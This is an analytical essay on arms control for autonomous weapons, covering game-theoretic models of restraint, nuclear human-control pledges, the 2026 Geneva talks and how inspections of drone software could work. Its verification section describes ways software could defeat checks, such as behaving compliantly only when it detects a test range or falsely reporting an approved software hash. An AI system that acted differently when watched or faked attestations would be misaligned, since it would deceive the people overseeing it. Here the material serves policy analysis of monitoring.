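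Let *q* be the probability that B restrains itself. On average, A gets 3*q* − 0.5(1 − *q*) by restraining itself and 2.5*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) by delegating, so restraint is better when *q* is above two thirds. If the shared loss from accidents is *c* instead of 1.5, the condition becomes *q* > 1 ÷ *c*. When *c* is 3, restraint is better if *q* is above one third. When *c* is 1 or less, restraint is never better, even if A is certain that B will restrain itself.

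Governments act on how much harm they believe their software could do. Leaders who think it never fails are playing the first game, whatever the true risk. Publishing the results of escalation tests might change that belief and so achieve some of what a treaty would.

The second table also subtracts for accident risk only once, even when both sides delegate. Two machines that can trigger each other are probably more dangerous than one. If the second machine lowered each side's payoff by another 1.5, mutual delegation would give each side −1, and A would do better to restrain itself whatever B did. But a government that expects to be attacked soon will worry more about reacting too slowly than about accidents. Nobody has measured these payoffs, and they are unlikely to be the same for both states.

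### What assurance each side needs

On the figures in the second table, A has to be more than two-thirds sure that B is not delegating. An imperfect inspection can provide that confidence. Suppose A starts at 50 per cent, and an inspection would expose a delegating rival with probability *d* and never falsely accuse a compliant one. A clean result raises A's confidence to 1 ÷ (2 − *d*), which is more than two thirds if *d* is above one half. If A starts at 30 per cent, the inspection has to catch nearly 80 per cent of violations.

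B needs the same confidence in A, and each has to know that the other has it. If B thinks A is still suspicious, B will expect A to delegate and will delegate first. Secret intelligence that reassures one side is therefore much less useful than an inspection both sides know about.

A state can also reduce how confident it needs to be in its rival's restraint by making its own forces harder to cripple in a surprise attack. If stronger defences raise A's payoff from −0.5 to 0 when it holds back and B does not, A needs to be only 50 per cent sure that B will hold back. This is a good reason to leave automatic missile interception out of any ban, because a ship that can survive the first salvo can wait for a human to decide what to do next.

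### Pledges on nuclear launch

Governments have made the most progress in agreeing limits on autonomy for nuclear weapons, probably because most of them see little to gain from letting a machine launch one. A leader who regards an automatic launch as a danger to their own country will keep a promise not to allow it, even if nobody monitors compliance.

The clearest written commitments concern nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep humans in control "for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting, but they did not define any terms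 or arrange inspections.

The 2022 wording is broader because "informing" covers the early-warning software that a president would rely on. The 2024 wording would allow software to detect an attack, classify it as genuine and recommend a response, as long as a person made the final decision. It would also allow a system like Perimeter, which left the launch to an officer.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now publicly pledged, in differing words, to keep humans in control. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it could not easily make the same pledge. By contrast, North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces provides for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. An enemy cannot tell whether "automatically" refers to standing orders for officers or to a computer.

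In the United States, the 2025 defence authorisation act makes it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" when carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The policy carries no penalty, and a later Congress could repeal it. The ban in the Senate's 2026 draft would be stricter.

A government can support human control over nuclear launches and still resist outside pressure to guarantee it. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command systems by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia both voted against it. Human control was already American policy, so the US vote is weak evidence that the United States wants to automate launches.

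The talks between Presidents Trump and Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026 produced remarks more than commitments. Catherine Thorbecke wrote that December in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China's published account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this. Bessent's version would cover far more than the 2024 pledge, but China has not confirmed it in writing, and neither his wording nor China's mentions nuclear weapons. Until a joint text appears, the 2024 pledge remains the firmer commitment.

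### The Political Declaration

The United States has preferred voluntary rules for other military uses of AI. It published the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a conference in The Hague in February 2023. States that endorse it agree to train people to avoid automation bias, test systems thoroughly, be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways, and have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses. Breaking Defense reported that Washington based these principles on Pentagon policies and feared that a treaty would hold back the countries that obeyed it without covering dangerous software outside weapons.

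More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia have not, so it offers no assurance between the rivals most likely to need it. A voluntary text can also change easily. The February 2023 version included a line on human control of nuclear weapons that was missing from the version states endorsed that November.

### The Geneva talks

Attempts to write binding rules have centred on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which states add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon. All the major military powers belong to it. The diplomat chairing its expert group gave this as one reason to favour the forum, in the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. But the CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

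On 29 October 2026, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5 to call on the CCW to move to negotiations on lethal autonomous weapons. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. China was among nine states that abstained. The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 November with several proposals to consider.

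Alongside those proposals, the table summarises the final document they adopted, as reported by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

| Proposal or decision | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven-state group | A binding protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
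| Draft by Peru's ambassador | A binding protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| Final document | An "instrument" of undecided legal form | 2028 | 10 a year |

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama argued that diplomats should settle the remaining disagreements in negotiations instead of discussing them again. Løvold (2026) points out in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that their proposal contained no specific prohibitions and left those to the negotiators.

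The United States said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits and that autonomous functions, used well, could reduce the danger to civilians. It also argued that governments could apply a voluntary document immediately and revise it as technology changed. Russia raised procedural objections and, according to JURIST, held that existing law already covers autonomous weapons.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the majority's text shrank over the last night. At about two in the morning, the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold favours a treaty, and some of the account rests on talk in the corridors,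 but the account is consistent with the final document.

Under the resulting two-year mandate, government experts will meet for ten days in 2027 and ten in 2028, write an instrument "by consensus", and recommend whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. The recommendation also needs consensus, so either the United States or Russia could block it in 2028.

Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Both assessments are fair. The previous mandate asked only for "elements" of an instrument, and the experts will now write the instrument itself, but the conference again postponed the years-long dispute over binding rules. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the expert group, had warned in March that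 waiting could mean being "overtaken by technological developments".

*US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) gives the campaign group Stop Killer Robots' figure of 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. During the conference, the same group counted 98 that supported negotiating one or were open to it. These counts need some care because being open to negotiations is a weaker position than favouring a treaty, and neither count shows how many of these states build autonomous weapons.

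The experts will start from the elements they agreed in September 2026. Under these, states should limit the types of target and the scale, duration and area of an operation, much as the ICRC recommends, and should be able to deactivate a weapon where feasible. The elements also include the principle that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. The ICRC complains that the experts agreed on no prohibitions and mostly restated general principles of the laws of war.

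Like the ICRC's limits, these elements would do more to protect civilians than to prevent escalation. The word "lethal" narrows them further by excluding machines that kill nobody, such as one that autonomously jams a rival's warning radar. Such a machine could start a war faster than one that shoots a sentry.

### Whether weapons rules reach advisers

Decision-support systems mostly fall outside the Geneva talks. The September elements cover only weapons that can attack without an operator's intervention. They exclude cases in which the person planning or carrying out an attack chooses the particular target and the timing. Lavender would be excluded because an officer approved each target, however briefly. A language model that recommended retaliation to a minister would be excluded too.

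In a submission to the UN, the United States argued for defining autonomous weapons by their function, selecting and engaging targets, rather than by how sophisticated their reasoning is. This keeps the definition from going out of date. It also means that a munition that homes in on a radar would count, while far more capable software that drew up a list of 1,000 targets for approval would not.

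A definition widened to include advice would also cover maps, weather forecasts and spreadsheets, since these inform attacks too, and a treaty that broad would be impossible to apply. A treaty could instead regulate the decision to attack, whatever software informs it. For example, states could agree that nobody may order an attack on another state's territory without evidence from a source independent of the software that recommended it. That rule would have caught some errors of the kind alleged at Minab, but states could not check whether their rivals followed it.

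The international texts that cover advisory software are not binding. The Political Declaration expressly includes decision-support systems, and the 2022 pledge by the United States, Britain and France covers the information used to make a nuclear decision. UN General Assembly resolution 79/239 of December 2024, which a later United Nations draft on autonomous weapons cites, deals with military AI more broadly. For now, the main limits on military advice from software will have to come from national law and the armed forces' own rules.

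### What inspectors could see

Past arms control worked best when inspectors could count the weapons. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors each watched the other side destroy whole classes of missile. The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year to check the number of missiles, bombers and warheads.

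Inspectors could do some of the same work with autonomous weapons. They could count drones and launchers, measure fuel tanks to estimate range, and check whether a patrol drone carries missiles that could sink a ship. They could also look for a radio antenna. The lack of one, as on the Zaporizhzhia drones, is good evidence that nobody could have steered the drone after launch. The presence of an antenna is much weaker evidence of human control, because the drone can still operate without using it.

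Inspectors can check a large fleet by sampling it. If 20 of 200 drones had forbidden hardware, an inspector who opened 20 at random would have about an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only four had it, the chance would fall to about 35 per cent, though four drones would give the cheating state a much smaller advantage.

### Why software defeats a simple inspection

A single setting may determine whether a drone needs human approval before it fires. Drones with either setting look identical, and a technician can change the setting in minutes, or over a radio link for the whole fleet at once. If inspectors open all 200 drones in a fleet on Monday and find none set to fire without approval, an update on Tuesday would make their result worthless. Removing the software also achieves little, because the owner can restore it from a copy on a memory stick, whereas a destroyed missile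 would take months or years to rebuild.

Reading the code would be of limited help. Even if a navy reluctantly shared it, inspectors would have to confirm that the drones were running the same code. Where a neural network makes the decisions, inspectors still couldn't read its rules.

A demonstration that a drone waits for approval has a similar weakness, because the drone could be programmed to wait only when it detects a test range. In 2015 American regulators disclosed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that reduced pollution only when it detected an emissions test.

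Many supervised weapons, including the Patriot, have an automatic mode for emergencies. Even a state that keeps its promise may therefore own hundreds of weapons that would break it if switched to that mode, and its rival will have to plan for that.

### Proposals that might help

**Hardware locks.** Since the 1960s, American nuclear weapons have had electronic locks that open only with a code. A drone could have a separate lock between its computer and its missile, so that the missile cannot fire until a person sends a signal to open it. Inspectors could examine a simple circuit far more easily than a neural network, and could seal it to reveal tampering. The lock would ensure that the signal came from outside the drone, but it could not guarantee that a person had considered the decision to fire, because the owner could have a computer on shore send the signal automatically.

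A state could deposit a cryptographic hash, or fingerprint, of its approved software with a neutral body, and inspectors could later check that drones were running the same version without seeing the code. But a drone running different software could be programmed to report the expected hash. The check would therefore need a chip that both sides trusted to measure the software accurately, and neither would readily trust a chip that the other had made.

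**Sealed records of attacks.** In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that each weapon keep a tamper-proof record of what its sensors showed and what the operator did. The state would keep the records secret but deposit their hashes, and if someone challenged an attack, it would have to open the record of that attack. This is the most practical of these ideas because it reveals little about how the weapon works. However, the records can expose a violation only after an attack, so they can't be used to check a retaliation system that has gone ten years without launching one.

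A state can sometimes judge for itself, from reaction times, whether a person approved a rival's response. If an air-defence battery switches on its targeting radar within half a second of every drone's approach, nobody is approving each response. A state that was cheating could program a 30-second delay to make it look as if a person was involved, but it would lose most of the speed it gained by cheating, at least until a war began and it removed the delay.

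Insiders can expose violations that other monitoring misses. Satellites and inspectors missed most of the Soviet biological weapons programme, which continued for years after the Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning such weapons. Defectors did much to expose it. A secret order to delegate retaliation to an autonomous system would involve programmers, officers and trainers, any of whom might reveal it. Legal protection for people who report violations would make disclosure more likely, though mainly in democracies.

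These methods need to detect cheating soon enough that the cheater doesn't gain overall. Suppose the two states play the first game every year. Compared with mutual restraint, a state that delegates in secret gains a point a year until its rival finds out and delegates too, and loses a point a year after that. If the state values each year's points 10 per cent less than the previous year's, it benefits from cheating only if it can stay hidden for seven years or more. Fairly slow inspections could therefore deter a patient government. They are less likely to deter a government that expects a war within months, because it hardly counts later years, yet this is when restraint matters most.

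### A ban, a binding treaty or voluntary norms

A complete ban is the easiest limit for rivals to recognise and remember, for the reasons Schelling gave about poison gas. States have also banned a weapon before any army adopted it, in the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which had 111 parties by May 2026. A partial treaty leaves whatever it omits unregulated. The disarmament group Reaching Critical Will makes this objection in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, and points out that states rejected partial coverage for anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons.

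Banning all autonomous weapons would be a mistake because it would remove the automatic guns that protect crews from missiles and so make surprise attacks more tempting. A ban's effect also depends on which states join. More than 160 states joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, but Russia, China and the United States stayed out. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all moved to leave, citing the danger from Russia, which had never accepted the same limits.

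A binding treaty could allow missile defence but forbid autonomous attacks on people, or it could restrict weapons to certain areas and times. It would do the most to protect civilians and would require governments to write the limits into military manuals, training and contracts. However, rivals could not see from outside whether many of the limits, such as those on duration, were being kept.

States can agree on voluntary norms quickly and update them easily, and the norms can cover advisory software that no treaty is likely to reach. The American case for them is therefore partly reasonable. But a state loses nothing by making or dropping such a promise, so the promise hardly changes a rival's estimate of *q*, and mutual restraint depends on that estimate.

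After Geneva, Løvold concluded that states wanting binding rules would have to pursue them elsewhere. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one without the United States and Russia, as other states did for mines and cluster munitions. Such a treaty might discourage sales and make some weapons disreputable. It would also restrain rivals that both joined, but it would do little about a clash between American and Chinese drones.

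A narrow agreement between two rival states seems more promising than a global one, and each side should be able to observe for itself whether the other is keeping to the terms. The two could agree that no drone will fire on a crewed vessel in peacetime or come within two kilometres of one, and that no uncrewed craft will carry nuclear weapons. Crews would see a breach of the distance rule the first time it happened, but confidence in the promise not to fire would take longer to build. A navy would need about 300 close encounters without a shot to be confident that the other side's drones fire in fewer than 1 per cent of them, and any software change would restart the count.
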